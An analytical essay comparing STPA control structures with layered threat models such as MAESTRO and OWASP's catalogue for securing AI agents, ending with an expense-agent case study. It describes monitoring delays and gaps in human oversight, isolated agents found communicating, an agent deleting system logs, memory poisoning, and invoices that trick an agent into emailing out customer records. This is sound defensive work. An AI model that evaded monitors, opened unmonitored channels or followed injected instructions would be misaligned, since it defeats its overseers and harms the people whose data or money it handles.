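OWASP's entries mostly describe something an attacker does to the agent or something harmful the agent does. T8, which covers missing logs, comes closest to treating an omission as a problem in itself. The unlogged call in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* would belong there.

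An attacker can cause an omission, for instance by overloading the agent so that it disconnects the infected machine too late. An analyst could then list T4 as a cause of the late command. But an analyst working through the catalogue will first associate T4 with a slow or expensive agent. To see that the delay matters, the analyst has to know that the agent's jobs include disconnecting machines, and roughly how quickly it has to do so.

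People above the agent can also do too little. Carlucci and colleagues, who applied STPA to a generic AI company's coding agent, list as a hazard that safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do or how independently it acts. This can happen without an attack, for example if the company switches to a more capable model and keeps its old safeguards. They also note that code reviewers judge each change separately, so nobody may notice the combined effect of many small changes. They list loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure as a loss, and think it can develop gradually, without any single dramatic failure.

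Someone using layers could add all of these to the lists, as Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt did with failures between agents. MAESTRO could include an entry for a command that comes too late, for example. But someone has to think of each addition first, whereas an analyst using STPA routinely considers lateness for every command.

### Leaks and stolen models

The theft of a model's weights is hard to place on a control diagram because the agent works exactly as before afterwards, and all of its commands may have been correct.

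Yu et al. argue that STPA-Sec puts too little emphasis on confidentiality, for two reasons. Analysts examine what a command does but neglect the channel that carries it, and they leave out anything that plays no part in controlling the process. When analyzing a car's software update, for example, they would look for forged requests and lost responses but might miss someone reading the traffic. Yu et al. cite other researchers who found similar gaps.

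Their own test results are more favourable to STPA-Sec than their argument is. They analysed the smartphone key with STPA-Sec and with their variant, STPA-DFSec, which replaces the control structure with a data flow diagram. At the start, they listed the leak of sensitive information as a vulnerability. Using ordinary STPA-Sec, they found that the phone could register correctly with the server while leaking the account name and password. They traced this to missing protection on the phone or the server, or to an eavesdropper between them.

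So the objection applies mainly when nobody has defined a confidentiality loss, and adding one in step 1 takes a single line. Leveson and Thomas list the loss of sensitive information as an example, and Carlucci and colleagues list the loss of intellectual property. The fit is still imperfect, because "The phone registers, but the password leaks" describes an outcome, and Leveson and Thomas want the description to give the circumstances that make the command unsafe. A better description is that the phone sends the password when the connection has no encryption.

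Model theft is harder to place on a control structure. Huang's list for layer 1 includes stealing a model by querying its interface until the answers are enough to build a copy. To represent this, the analyst has to draw whatever grants access to the interface as a controller, and then notice that it keeps granting access for too long. If the thief copies the weights from a server instead, the analyst needs another controller, which decides who may read the storage. A diagram with only the agent, its tools and its users would omit both controllers, but MAESTRO already lists model theft as a threat.

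### Flaws too small for the diagram

Control structures omit detail by design. Carlucci and colleagues, for example, left out separate boxes for monitoring, code review, sandboxing and access control because these would have made their structure too dense for its purpose. The omitted detail can matter, though, because an attacker may need only one bug in the sandbox.

An STPA-Sec scenario can leave out a lot of detail. In Yu et al., the scenario that somebody maliciously modifies the phone's software corresponds to three scenarios in the data-flow analysis: the software skips the encryption but reports success, an attacker swaps the genuine key for a forged one, or an attacker alters the encryption algorithm. A developer would have to test for each of these separately.

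The mapping also works in reverse. A flaw in one data channel can affect registering, logging in and locking the door, because all three use that channel. Yu et al. conclude that STPA-Sec locates the problem in a use of the system, while their variant locates it in a processing step. They designed the variant and carried out both analyses themselves, on a toy example.

Defenders of STPA can say that the abstraction is temporary. Leveson and Thomas start with a simple diagram and add sensors and actuators in step 4. Thomas recommends looking for solutions to the general scenarios first, and going into detail only for those without one. For example, the company can introduce the backup check without knowing which bug might lead to the deletion.

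This saves a lot of work, but somebody still has to write the backup check, and the diagram won't show a bug that lets a request skip it. Yu et al. mention another extension, STPA-SafeSec, that links the abstract control structure to real components. Layers do something similar with less effort, since they give the analyst a list of typical weaknesses for each component. The objection is therefore right about implementation flaws, because a control structure can show which component most needs inspection, but the inspection has to be done separately.

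### A tool that can run anything

The maintenance agent has a few named commands. Many real agents also have a tool that runs whatever code the model writes, which appears on a control structure as a single arrow labelled "run command". *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes a scenario in which a user asks an agent based on AutoGPT, an early open-source program for autonomous agents, to free up disk space by cleaning logs. The agent makes a plan, deletes the entire directory of system logs, and destabilises the machine.

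Applying the four types of unsafe control action to "run command" produces something like "the agent runs a command when the command is harmful", which is useless. The promise of completeness depends on a list of all possible commands, which nobody can write.

One solution is to describe commands by their effects. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with broad actions, such as making an aircraft climb, before listing individual buttons and levers. For an agent that can run code, the broad actions might be deleting files, sending data outside the company, changing permissions and starting other programs. "The agent deletes logs that other programs still need" would cover the scenario in the survey, whatever code the agent used.

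Describing effects makes step 3 manageable again, but enforcement remains a problem. Software meant to block the deletion can inspect only the code, and no program can reliably predict what arbitrary code will do. Limiting what the code can reach is easier. Code in a sandbox without network access can't send data anywhere. If the storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days and the agent can't change that setting, most deletions are reversible.

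### From losses to rules on tool calls

Doshi and colleagues avoid the problem by giving an agent only a few tools and restricting how it combines them. They restrict combinations because calls that look harmless individually can cause harm together. In a GitHub case they cite, hidden instructions led an agent to read private code and then post it publicly. An agent may have good reasons to read private files and to publish text, but not to publish the private code it has just read.

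They use the calendar agent from the previous section, which revealed a medical appointment to colleagues. The route from STPA to enforceable rules has five stages:

1. The developers list everyone the agent affects. The user is affected directly, and the other people at a meeting indirectly.
2. They ask what each person values and turn it into a loss. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak. The attendees value timely information, so the loss is a late notice.
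3. They look for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as private details in an email, and decide which losses are important enough to address.
4. They write requirements in ordinary language. For the calendar agent, these are the two already mentioned, on privacy and on notices to attendees.
5. They turn the requirements into rules that software can check without interpreting them.

The privacy requirement becomes a rule on data flows. People who aren't attending an event may not see any of its details, anything the agent derives from private data is at least as private, and an email must not contain data that its recipient may not see. The notice requirement becomes a rule on the order of tool calls. After every change to an event, the agent must next email each attendee.

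The data-flow rule is difficult to apply because everything an agent reads goes into the same text, where one private event title can influence all its later output. Doshi and colleagues suggest several ways to handle this. The strictest is to forbid emails once the agent has listed the user's events. Developers could also remove unrelated events from the text before the agent writes an email, allow only approved templates, or ask the user to confirm emails that leave the company. The software could also ask the user when a tool labels data as possibly personal.

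The strictest option would conflict with the rule about notices. The agent has to list the events to find a clash, and the strictest option then forbids the email it must send to attendees after moving a meeting. The developers can't have both rules unless another program sends the notices. This kind of conflict would be easier to spot on a control structure, which Doshi and colleagues don't draw.

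The rule about notices prevents an omission that can happen without an attacker, so an analyst who applied OWASP's list to the calendar agent would have little reason to write it. Doshi and colleagues found the rule by asking what the attendees value, without a table of unsafe control actions. Their example therefore supports starting from losses more than it supports the control structure.

The evidence that the rules work comes from the Alloy model, where a limited search found no leaks with the rules in place. The modelled agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. However, the test did not include a language model. Software to intercept a real agent's calls is still only planned, as are measurements of how many risky combinations the rules catch, how much useful work they prevent, and how often they require user confirmation.

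Doshi and colleagues partly concede the problem of open-ended actions. They deliberately limit themselves to agents with a specific task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Their labels for tools do include "execute", so a rule could keep private data away from a tool that runs code. But the label is the same whether the code deletes last year's logs or all of them, so the software would have to block both, allow both, or ask the user every time. Asking every time would tire the reviewer, as in T10, and Doshi and colleagues warn that people get used to frequent notifications.

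For a narrow agent, the company can solve the problem by replacing the tool that runs code with a few specific ones, such as a command that deletes logs older than 30 days. The analyst can then apply the four types of unsafe control action to each tool. A general coding agent would lose most of its usefulness that way, so the analyst can instead list dangerous effects rather than commands. The company then has to rely on limits around the tool, such as the sandbox and recoverable storage, to contain any effects the analyst missed.

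## Which model shows the feedback paths

An analyst who draws a control structure has to include feedback paths, the routes by which news of a problem reaches a person or program that can act on it. A layered model can be completed without them. Feedback matters because most limits around an agent only allow time to respond, which helps little if the news doesn't arrive. For example, a storage system that keeps deleted files for 30 days helps only if somebody notices a mistaken deletion within that time.

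### Five paths and four ways to fail

The agent that looks after a small company's computers depends on five kinds of feedback path. The agent gets feedback from tool results and stored memory. The head of IT gets it from logs and alerts, and the colleague who reviews deletions gets it from approval requests. The results of the agent's work may also reach the people who train or update it, and so influence a later version. On any of these paths, information can be missing, false, late or unread.

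| Path | Missing | False | Late | Unread | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool results | The copying tool never replies | The tool reports "copy complete" after copying half the files | The result arrives after the agent's next command | The agent overlooks a warning in a long reply | The agent deletes the old backup when the new one is incomplete |
| Stored memory | Nobody saved the head of IT's correction | An outsider planted a note | The note describes a site that has since closed | The agent doesn't retrieve the note | The agent repeats a mistake that somebody has already corrected |
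| Logs and alerts | The software doesn't record some calls | The agent can edit its own log | The alert comes after an infection has spread | The alert goes to a mailbox that nobody opens | The head of IT leaves a faulty agent running |
| Human review | The request omits the state of the other backups | The agent's summary misdescribes the command | The request arrives minutes before a deadline | The colleague approves without reading | The colleague approves the deletion of the only intact backup |
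| Training and updates | Nobody records failed restorations | The records count every finished task as a success | The correction waits for next year's release | Developers collect incident reports but don't use them | The new version makes the same mistake |

A failure to read information is the easiest kind to overlook because every component works. If nobody reads an alert, for example, inspecting the monitoring tool and the mail server would find nothing wrong, since the tool detected the problem and the server delivered the alert.

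A design choice can also reduce the information that a feedback path carries. Agents usually add every tool result to the text the model reads. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) studies a newer design, in which the model writes a single program that calls several tools and runs in a separate environment. Only the final result returns to the model, which makes the agent faster and cheaper. In the paper's example, the program reads a data file of several gigabytes, filters the rows and calculates summary statistics. If the filter wrongly dropped a tenth of the rows, the model would receive a plausible average with no sign of the error, whereas an agent that worked step by step might have seen the number of rows fall.

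*Who Analyses the Analyser?* identifies a hazard in which the software silently attributes two documents to different versions of the model. Even if neither document is false, someone comparing them could mistake a change in the model for a change in the system under analysis.

Human review is often nominal. Doshi and colleagues observe that some developers check every change a coding agent makes, while many let it act with little oversight.

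### What a stack of layers leaves out

A control structure shows who receives an agent's monitoring signals, which a layered architecture leaves out. Suppose two companies run the same agent with the same monitoring software. One sends alerts to an engineer who can stop the agent, and the other sends them to the mailbox of someone who left last year. An inventory by layers would be the same for both companies. To draw a control structure, the analyst has to decide where the arrow from the agent ends, and would find that nobody receives the alerts at the second company.

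A careful analyst using MAESTRO could still ask who reads the alerts. A fairer test of the method is whether its materials would lead an analyst to ask this. The obvious place to check is layer 5, which covers evaluation and observability.

The threats Huang lists there are mostly attacks on the monitoring, so they cover information that is missing or false. None of them involves an alert that comes too late or that nobody reads. The entry on poisoned monitoring data describes an attacker hiding an incident from security teams, but it doesn't cover what those teams could do if they saw the incident or how quickly they would need to see it.

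Some feedback paths also avoid layer 5. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network. It assigns incoming measurements to layer 2, the agent's reasoning to layer 1 and the distribution of alerts to layer 7. These assignments make sense because layer 5 is for monitoring the agents themselves. But a network engineer waiting for a warning depends on layers 2, 1 and 7 in that order, so reading the layers from bottom to top would give the wrong sequence. The paper lists quick fixes to a single layer among MAESTRO's benefits. Such a fix could protect the measurements without speeding up a slow alert.

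The cross-layer step comes closer to showing feedback paths. Huang's main example, in which poisoned data reaches the model at its next update, follows the feedback path through training. He treats it as a route for an attacker, so the example includes the poisoned data but not the developer who decides to update the model. An analyst using a control structure would draw the developer as a controller and the update as a control action, then ask what the developer knows about the data at the time of the update. The developer might be relying on a test score from before the poisoning.

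Huang tells analysts to consider how a vulnerability in one layer could affect the others. This works for poisoned data, because that weakness spreads. It works less well when alerts go to a mailbox nobody opens, since neither the monitoring tool nor the mail server is vulnerable. The community playbook comes closer with its pattern for overwhelmed reviewers, but that is a different problem from having no one read the alerts.

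Version 2 of MAESTRO adds cross-cutting layers for monitoring and governance, which could fill part of this gap. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a draft whose review period closed in July, defines the control plane as what an "Agent Owner" uses to orchestrate, monitor and govern the layers. This definition specifies a controller and what it observes, both of which were missing from the 2025 stack.

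The Alliance also stresses that the control plane consists of control surfaces spread across all ten layers, rather than a single product, layer or service. Together, these surfaces let the owner keep authority over the agent. That is probably a realistic description of how companies govern their agents, but a drawing of the ten layers can't show such a control plane as a connected whole. Showing it would require a control structure, with the owner, the control surfaces and the information that comes back from each one. It is also unclear how this distributed control plane fits with the "centralized" Trust Control Plane in the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement of MAESTRO v2.

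### Layers with a flow diagram beside them

Supporters of the layered method can point to an analysis that did find a hidden feedback path. Felendler and colleagues apply MAESTRO to agents that write their own programs and identify sixteen classes of attack. They put feedback loops and error handling in layer 5. When a program fails, the error message usually goes back to the model word for word, and the model uses it to write a corrected program, which then runs. Whoever controls the message can therefore influence what the agent runs next. They call this an "implicit control channel", and the name fits because the feedback works as a command even though its author has no authority over the agent.

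They tested attacks of this kind on several language models and concluded that filtering the model's input isn't enough, so companies should also check the generated code and isolate the environment where it runs. This practical result came from a layered analysis, though layers supposedly hide this kind of path.

As well as by layer, the attacks are sorted by the stages of the agent's work, from finding tools and writing the program to running it and returning the result. A diagram of these stages makes the feedback loop easy to see, because a failed program leads back to the writing stage. The layer labels split the path from a tool back to the model, since the tool's normal reply is labeled layer 7 and its error message layer 5.

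In the community playbook, *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* similarly has analysts identify the data flows before they search for threats. In *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework*, MAESTRO's creator, Huang (2026), also integrates MAESTRO with a nine-part approach to designing agents. So it would be unfair to judge the layered method as if its users had only a stack of layers.

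A data-flow diagram shows processes, data stores, and outside people or systems, with arrows for the data that moves between them. If an alert went to an abandoned mailbox, the diagram would show no arrow leaving that mailbox, and an attentive analyst would notice. But the diagram has two weaknesses for mapping feedback. It uses the same kind of arrow for commands and reports, so it doesn't prompt the analyst to check that every command has a report coming back. And analysts who track valuable assets will follow passwords and customer records but may miss a short message saying that a backup failed, because it contains nothing worth stealing.

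The analyst can easily fix both weaknesses by marking each arrow as a command or a report, and noting who acts on each report and how soon that person needs it. The data-flow diagram then shows most of what a control structure would show. The layers still help the analyst check for missing components, but the marked arrows show the feedback.

Control structures also have gaps. An upward arrow looks the same whether the information takes a second or a week to arrive, so the diagram shows a delay only if the analyst writes it down. The feedback path through training and updates is also easy to leave out. Barrett and colleagues modelled the people overseeing an AI only while the system was in operation, and a diagram with that boundary leaves out the developers who would receive the results.

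### A coding agent inside an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues systematically search for feedback paths around a coding agent that an AI company uses on its own software. By their definition, control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition depends on feedback, because people who learn of a change too late have lost control even if they have the authority to undo it.

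The company is a composite that the researchers reconstructed from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with laws and reports on particular models. They assumed it already has strong safeguards, including monitoring, human code review, sandboxes and a process for handling incidents, and asked which risks remain. They then used three methods, each for a different question.

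**STECA**, or Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, checks whether a plan for running a system is complete. It needs a document that describes who the controllers are, what they may do and what information they receive. AI companies don't publish such a document, so the researchers wrote one from public sources. In a first pass, they used only company publications and enacted laws, and recorded an absence wherever these didn't cover a governance matter. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside research, investigative reporting and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each one as evidenced, violated or unknown. For each unknown, they specified the information for the company to disclose.

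The first pass produced a table of 21 control relationships, with a controller, a control action, a controlled process and a feedback channel in each row. It has fifteen controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles. The researchers derived about 50 findings from it. The published record was fairly detailed on monitoring and enforcement, and much thinner on who sets the policies. Six rows have no named controller, no described feedback, or neither:

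| Control action | Controller | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the policy on what the model may access | None named | None described |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write quarterly summaries | None named | None described |
| Pause, restrict or reroute the model | None named | None described |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | None named | The incident itself |
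| Decide how far to scale up capabilities and deployment | Executive safety officer | None described |
| Allow temporary internal use before a full audit | Executive safety officer | None described |

California law requires the risk assessment and the incident reports, so an outsider might expect to find out who handles them. The last two rows matter as much for a study of feedback, because the documents name the officer who decides, but the researchers found no description of the information that officer relies on. A company could say who is responsible without explaining how that person would know that a decision had been wrong.

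Some rows that look complete have smaller gaps. Employees can report worrying behaviour by a model, but the record describes no way for them to learn what happened next. An AI monitor reviews old records of the agent's sessions, but the documents don't specify who receives its findings. MAESTRO would presumably place this monitor in layer 5 alongside the one that checks recent sessions, although only the monitor for recent sessions has a documented route to a human reviewer.

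### Thirty minutes

That route has three stages. An AI monitor reads the agent's sessions, including its reasoning, and flags suspicious ones. A second stage discards most of the flags and summarises the rest. A small team then reads tens of cases a week. According to OpenAI's account of monitoring its own coding agents, a person sees a case after about 30 minutes.

Half an hour is quick for a human team, but an agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds could make 180 more calls before anybody looked. The 30 minutes also start only when the interaction ends, and some tasks described in the sources last hours or a whole day. If monitoring begins after a session is over, as the researchers understand from OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions, an error in the first minute of an eight-hour session could go unreviewed for about eight and a half hours. Companies block some actions by highly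 autonomous agents before they happen, but a change that those safeguards let through may still reach the shared code before the monitor's warning arrives.

The researchers' STPA control structure has three controllers, the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent, with the company's code below them as the controlled process. One unsafe control action is the safety team shutting down an instance of the agent after it has produced harmful output. The researchers suggest that the warning may have reached the team late, or that the team may have known in time but lost hours to its own approval procedure. A faster monitor would help only in the first case.

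A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios. The researchers checked them, then had a second instance of the model sort them into general types. The published list has 35 types, nine of which concern feedback. Some of the nine match failures in the table of five paths: delayed or lost signals, false signals, signals buried among routine messages, and signals missing from the controller's usual screen. In subtler types, a controller receives correct information that applied to a different situation, or an accurate measurement of the wrong thing, such as the number of finished tasks when the controller needed to know whether the work was safe.

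One resulting constraint is that the system should slow the agent down or hold back its output whenever oversight can't keep up. This is more useful than "monitor the agent" because it specifies what should happen when monitoring falls behind.

The diagram is less detailed than the 21-row table and has no separate boxes for monitoring. An analyst with only the diagram would see that the safety team receives feedback, but not that software discards most of the warnings first. The researchers do, however, list it as a hazard when only automated components filter critical information before it reaches a person. For a question like this, the level of detail can matter as much as the choice between layers and control structures.

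### When every part works

The third method, **FRAM** (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), is for gradual decline. Analysts describe the work as a set of functions, such as writing code or reviewing it, and record which outputs feed into which other functions. They then ask what could happen if several functions performed at the poor end of their acceptable range at the same time, without any of them failing.

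The researchers modelled six functions and found four patterns:

- **Correlated drift.** The same policies govern the developer, the agent, code review and monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, staff add exceptions and remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and all the safeguards weaken together.
- **A new model under old monitoring.** The company upgrades the agent overnight, but has calibrated its monitoring to the previous version.
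- **Saturation of the codebase.** The agent's code, tests and documentation become part of the material it reads before its next task. If it has a systematic bias, the tests that should expose the bias gradually come to share it.
- **Review guided by the agent's explanation.** The reviewer reads the agent's reasons together with the code, and tends to check whether the code matches the reasons. A careful reviewer with plenty of time is still open to this influence.

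The third pattern is the slowest path in the table of five, and here it doesn't need training. The agent's past work returns as context for its next task, where it looks like independent evidence of how the company writes software. An analyst could draw this loop on a control structure, with the code as both the process and the source of feedback. But every arrow would be present and working, so the analyst might see no reason to worry. An analyst using FRAM would also ask what the loop does after a thousand rounds.

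Carlucci and colleagues discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the company's safeguards and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. They report this, which makes the remaining four more credible, although none is confirmed.

The analysis has considerable limits. Its FRAM part relies on public documents, which show how companies describe their work, but FRAM works best when analysts can watch what people actually do. The method also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards, so it doesn't cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to avoid detection. It assumes that technology behaves steadily, and the researchers had to drop that assumption for the agent. The STPA results cover only part of what a full analysis would produce. Language models suggested candidate scenarios and patterns, which may have skewed the selection.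 The researchers don't rank the findings because they have no data on how often anything happens.

The study also compares its methods with testing the model, not with a layered threat model, so it shows that system-level methods can find feedback problems that tests of the model would miss. It can't show how many of those problems a MAESTRO team with a good data-flow diagram would have found.

Because the paper emphasizes time, it recommends that companies track how long it takes to get from an alert to an intervention, how fast the agent's changes grow relative to the reviewers' capacity, and how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated. Since exact figures could help an attacker, it suggests giving them to an auditor in confidence and publishing summaries.

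### Paths that nobody drew

Both kinds of model can miss real links between components, however detailed they are, because analysts draw the system that its designers describe. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating. A diagram of the intended design would have shown no link between those agents, whether it grouped them by layer or by authority.

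People can know that such links are possible and still not draw them. One of the company documents behind Carlucci and colleagues' analysis acknowledges that "models will discover unmonitored channels", but their STPA diagram shows the agent as a single box, so it can't include an arrow between two copies. None of the 21 control actions specifically limits what copies of the agent tell each other. A reader can't tell from the diagram whether a connection was left out for simplicity or doesn't exist.

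A layered inventory helps somewhat here because it lists the machines, data stores and services that supposedly separate agents share, all of which deserve inspection. With STPA, an analyst can state the hazard without knowing the route. "Agents that should be isolated can influence each other" is a valid hazard in step 1, and the matching constraint is that they must stay isolated. The analyst can then ask which controller enforces the constraint and how it would learn of a breach. If the answer is that the design makes a breach impossible, the diagram has no feedback path for the assumption that everything else depends on.

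Tests can provide part of that feedback. A company could regularly check whether one isolated agent can affect another, and send the result to someone with the authority to stop both. But testers will try only the routes they have thought of, so the company also needs people to study what its agents do in ordinary use and to redraw the diagram when the records don't match it.

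## One expense agent analysed with both models

A case study in OWASP's guide of April 2025 gives a layered analysis, by people who favour the method, of an agent that processes employees' expense claims. Nobody appears to have published a control structure for the same agent. Building one takes only a few tables and allows a comparison of what each model leads an analyst to fix.

### The published analysis, layer by layer

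The agent reads a claim and its receipt, looks up the company's expense policy, and approves or rejects the claim. MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, which summarises the guide's findings, describes a single agent with document retrieval, tools and a human reviewer. The threats are plausible scenarios based on common designs, not incidents at real companies. The guide covers multi-agent systems, but according to MAESTRO, all seven layers still apply to single agents.

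Elevate Consult gives more detail on the components. The table combines the two accounts and gives the threats by name.

| Layer | In the expense agent | Example threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model that reads claims and applies the rules | It approves one of two identical claims and flags the other |
| 2. Data operations | A searchable database of expense policies and past claims | The policy changes but the database keeps the old text |
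| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that runs the steps and calls the approval tools | The agent skips validation and goes straight to approval |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, network connections and the agent's account in the finance system | Somebody accidentally publishes the account's credentials with the code |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs of the agent's actions and decisions | An attacker deletes only the entries about fraudulent claims |
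| 6. Security and compliance | Access controls and the software that applies each employee's limits | A new employee gets a limit that is too high |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Human oversight and connections to outside systems | An attacker disrupts the payment system |

Elevate Consult doesn't assign the last two threats to a layer, so they appear beside the components they affect. The human reviewer is also hard to place, because Elevate Consult puts human oversight in layer 7, while Agentic Threat Modeling puts the reviewer, who spot-checks the agent's decisions, in layer 5.

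MAESTRO's summary lists seven threats within single layers, and four of them need no attacker: inconsistent decisions, outdated policy text, skipped validation, and limits taken from the wrong policy. The December 2025 edition of OWASP's catalogue lists nine threats to an expense agent, and all nine examples involve an attacker. The layers probably helped MAESTRO find threats that need no attacker, since an analyst who asks what could go wrong with a policy database is likely to think of outdated policies.

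The two lists describe slightly different systems. One of OWASP's nine examples involves a separate agent that keeps the logs, and in another a compromised human-resources agent grants fraudulent salary increases. MAESTRO's version has only one agent.

In the MAESTRO analysis, the most dangerous finding is the invented receipt rule, which passes from the model to the database and then to the approval tool. Agentic Threat Modeling gives the example of a model that might state the correct policy 99 times and the invented one once. Testing could easily miss an error that rare, but once the agent stores the false rule, it can apply that rule to every later claim.

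### A control structure for the same agent

The control structure below is new and doesn't come from OWASP or MAESTRO. It keeps the agent and the reviewer, here called the approver, and adds a finance manager, because the published accounts include changes to the expense policy but not who makes them. It also separates payment from approval. In Agentic Threat Modeling's walkthrough, approving a claim triggers the payment, and an analyst who treats them as one command can't ask what happens if only one of them goes wrong.

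The company wants to avoid three losses: paying money it doesn't owe, leaving employees without money it does owe, and letting outsiders obtain confidential records. Each has a matching hazard:

- **Wrong payment:** the company is about to pay money it doesn't owe.
- **Missed payment:** a valid claim isn't moving towards payment.
- **Exposed records:** people outside the company can reach confidential records.

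| Controller | Control action | Controlled process | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Set the policy; suspend the agent | The agent | Monthly spending report, logs, complaints |
| Approver | Approve or refuse an escalated claim | The claim | The receipt and the agent's summary |
| Agent | Request receipt | The claim, which waits for the employee | The receipt, or no reply |
| Agent | Approve | The claim | The claim's new status |
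| Agent | Reject | The claim | The claim's new status, perhaps an appeal |
| Agent | Escalate | The claim, which joins the approver's queue | The approver's decision |
| Agent | Issue payment | The payment system | A confirmation or an error message |
| Agent | Write to memory | The agent's stored notes | The note, when the agent retrieves it |

"Escalate" is a borderline case. The agent has no authority over the approver, so its message to her is feedback. But it can put a claim on hold and place it in her queue, and the table treats that as the control action.

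There is a problem in the feedback column. An employee will probably appeal if the agent rejects a valid claim, but a fraudster will keep quiet if it approves a false one, so the finance manager hears about wrong rejections and almost never about wrong approvals. If she adjusts the agent in response to complaints, it will become steadily more lenient. The spot checks in Agentic Threat Modeling's version would correct this if the reviewer samples approved claims and the results reach the manager.

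The manager also gets no feedback on whether a new policy has reached the agent. The monthly report shows how much the company spent, but not which rules the agent applied.

### Twenty-four cells

The agent has six control actions, and each can be unsafe in four ways, which gives 24 cells to consider. Each entry below describes when the command, or its absence, would be dangerous.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
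|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request receipt | The claim needs a receipt and has none | The claim already has one, and the payment deadline is near | After the payment | n/a |
| Approve | The claim is valid and complete | The claim breaks the current policy | Before the agent has checked the receipt | n/a |
| Reject | The claim is false, and a later attempt could succeed | The claim is valid | Before the employee has had time to send the receipt | n/a |
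| Escalate | The amount is above the agent's limit | The claim is routine, and the approver's queue is full | After the payment | n/a |
| Issue payment | The claim has approval, and the employee is still waiting | An earlier payment went through, or the account isn't the employee's | Before the approver decides, or after she withdraws her approval | n/a |
| Write to memory | The policy has changed | The note presents something as policy that isn't | The agent records "paid" before the bank confirms | A temporary exception stays in memory after it expires |

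Nineteen of the 24 cells describe a possible danger. The other five don't apply because approving a claim or sending a single transfer has no duration.

Several entries, such as the hazard of approving a bad claim, are obvious to any finance department. The last cell is more useful because it shows that the agent has no command for deleting a note. If the company raises the hotel limit for one week because of a trade fair, the agent can store the exception but can't remove it afterwards. The analyst should therefore include "delete from memory" as a seventh control action, which adds four cells.

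To turn the cells into unsafe control actions, the analyst writes each one out with its context and its hazard. These nine seem the most important:

1. The agent approves a claim when the claim breaks the current policy (wrong payment).
2. The agent approves a claim before it has checked the receipt (wrong payment).
3. The agent doesn't escalate a claim when the amount is above its limit (wrong payment).
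4. The agent escalates a routine claim when the approver already has more claims than she can examine (wrong payment, because she may start approving without reading).
5. The agent issues a payment when an earlier payment for the same claim has gone through (wrong payment).
6. The agent issues a payment after the approver has withdrawn her approval (wrong payment).
7. The agent doesn't write a new rule to memory when its later decisions will rely on the old one (wrong or missed payment).
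8. The agent records a claim as paid before the bank has confirmed the transfer (missed payment, if the transfer then fails).
9. The agent keeps a temporary exception in memory after the exception has expired (wrong payment).

The layered material already covers or nearly covers at least five of these. The invented receipt rule leads to approval against the current policy, and approval before the receipt check is the skipped validation step in the published analysis. The overloaded approver is T10, and the rule missing from memory is much like the outdated policy text in layer 2. The withdrawn approval resembles an entry in MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* about permissions that change after an agent checks them but before it acts. MAESTRO assigns that entry to layers 3 and 6, so its lists do include some timing problems.

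No cell, including these nine, leads to exposed records. An analyst who compares the cells with the hazards will notice this and should suspect that the diagram is missing a command.

The people in the diagram need cells too. The finance manager can set the policy and suspend the agent, and the approver can approve or refuse claims, which adds four commands and 16 cells. In one cell, the approver approves an escalated claim that is false. In another, the manager doesn't suspend the agent while it is approving false claims, which is quite likely if she hears only about wrong rejections.

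### Memory poisoning, tool misuse and tired reviewers

In OWASP's example of memory poisoning (T1), a fraudster keeps submitting slightly altered false claims until the agent treats them as normal. In the layered model, the change happens in layer 2, which holds the memory, although the matrix in Agentic Threat Modeling marks T1 in three columns. OWASP's mitigations for T1 include checking what goes into memory, authenticating whoever has access to it, keeping sessions separate, and taking snapshots so that staff can restore an earlier version.

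Authentication wouldn't stop this fraud, because the fraudster may be a real employee using the ordinary claim form, and the agent writes the notes itself. Checking each note individually might not help either, because a note such as "a claim for a $140 client dinner arrived on Tuesday" is true. Snapshots would be useful afterwards, if the company wants to restore the memory to its state before the fraud.

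On the control structure, this threat could cause two unsafe control actions: the agent saves a claim as an example of normal spending without anyone confirming that it was genuine, and it later approves a claim that breaks the policy. The company could therefore let only the approver's decisions become examples for later claims. It could also have ordinary software compare each claim with the written policy before approval, which would also stop the invented receipt rule. The software could check amounts and receipts but not whether the dinner had a business purpose. So an analyst who places T1 on the layers is likely to protect the store, while one who places it on the control structure is likely to change what the agent may learn from. The snapshots come only from OWASP's list.

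Tool misuse (T2) gives a very different result. In OWASP's example, an attacker submits a malformed invoice that passes as valid and tricks the agent into exporting customer records and emailing them to the attacker. The email tool is a trusted function, so the agent sends the message without further checks.

An analyst who lists the agent's components by layer will include the email tool and the connection to the customer records, and will then find T2 among the threats to tools, along with its checks, rate limits and logs. The control structure above misses the attack because the agent's six commands don't include "export records" or "send email". The published descriptions of the agent's work concern reading, checking and approving claims, so a diagram of that work can easily omit other actions the agent is able to take.

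No command leads to the hazard of exposed records, which is a clue that the analysis has missed some. An analyst who asks why, and then checks the agent's actual permissions, will find both missing commands. The analyst will probably also ask why an expense agent can export customer records at all. Removing this ability is a better fix than monitoring it.

Tool misuse could also affect a command that is on the diagram. Suppose an invoice contains the attacker's bank details and the agent uses them. The unsafe control action is paying into an account that isn't the employee's. The payment tool could accept only a claim number and take the account from the payroll records, so no text in an invoice could change the destination.

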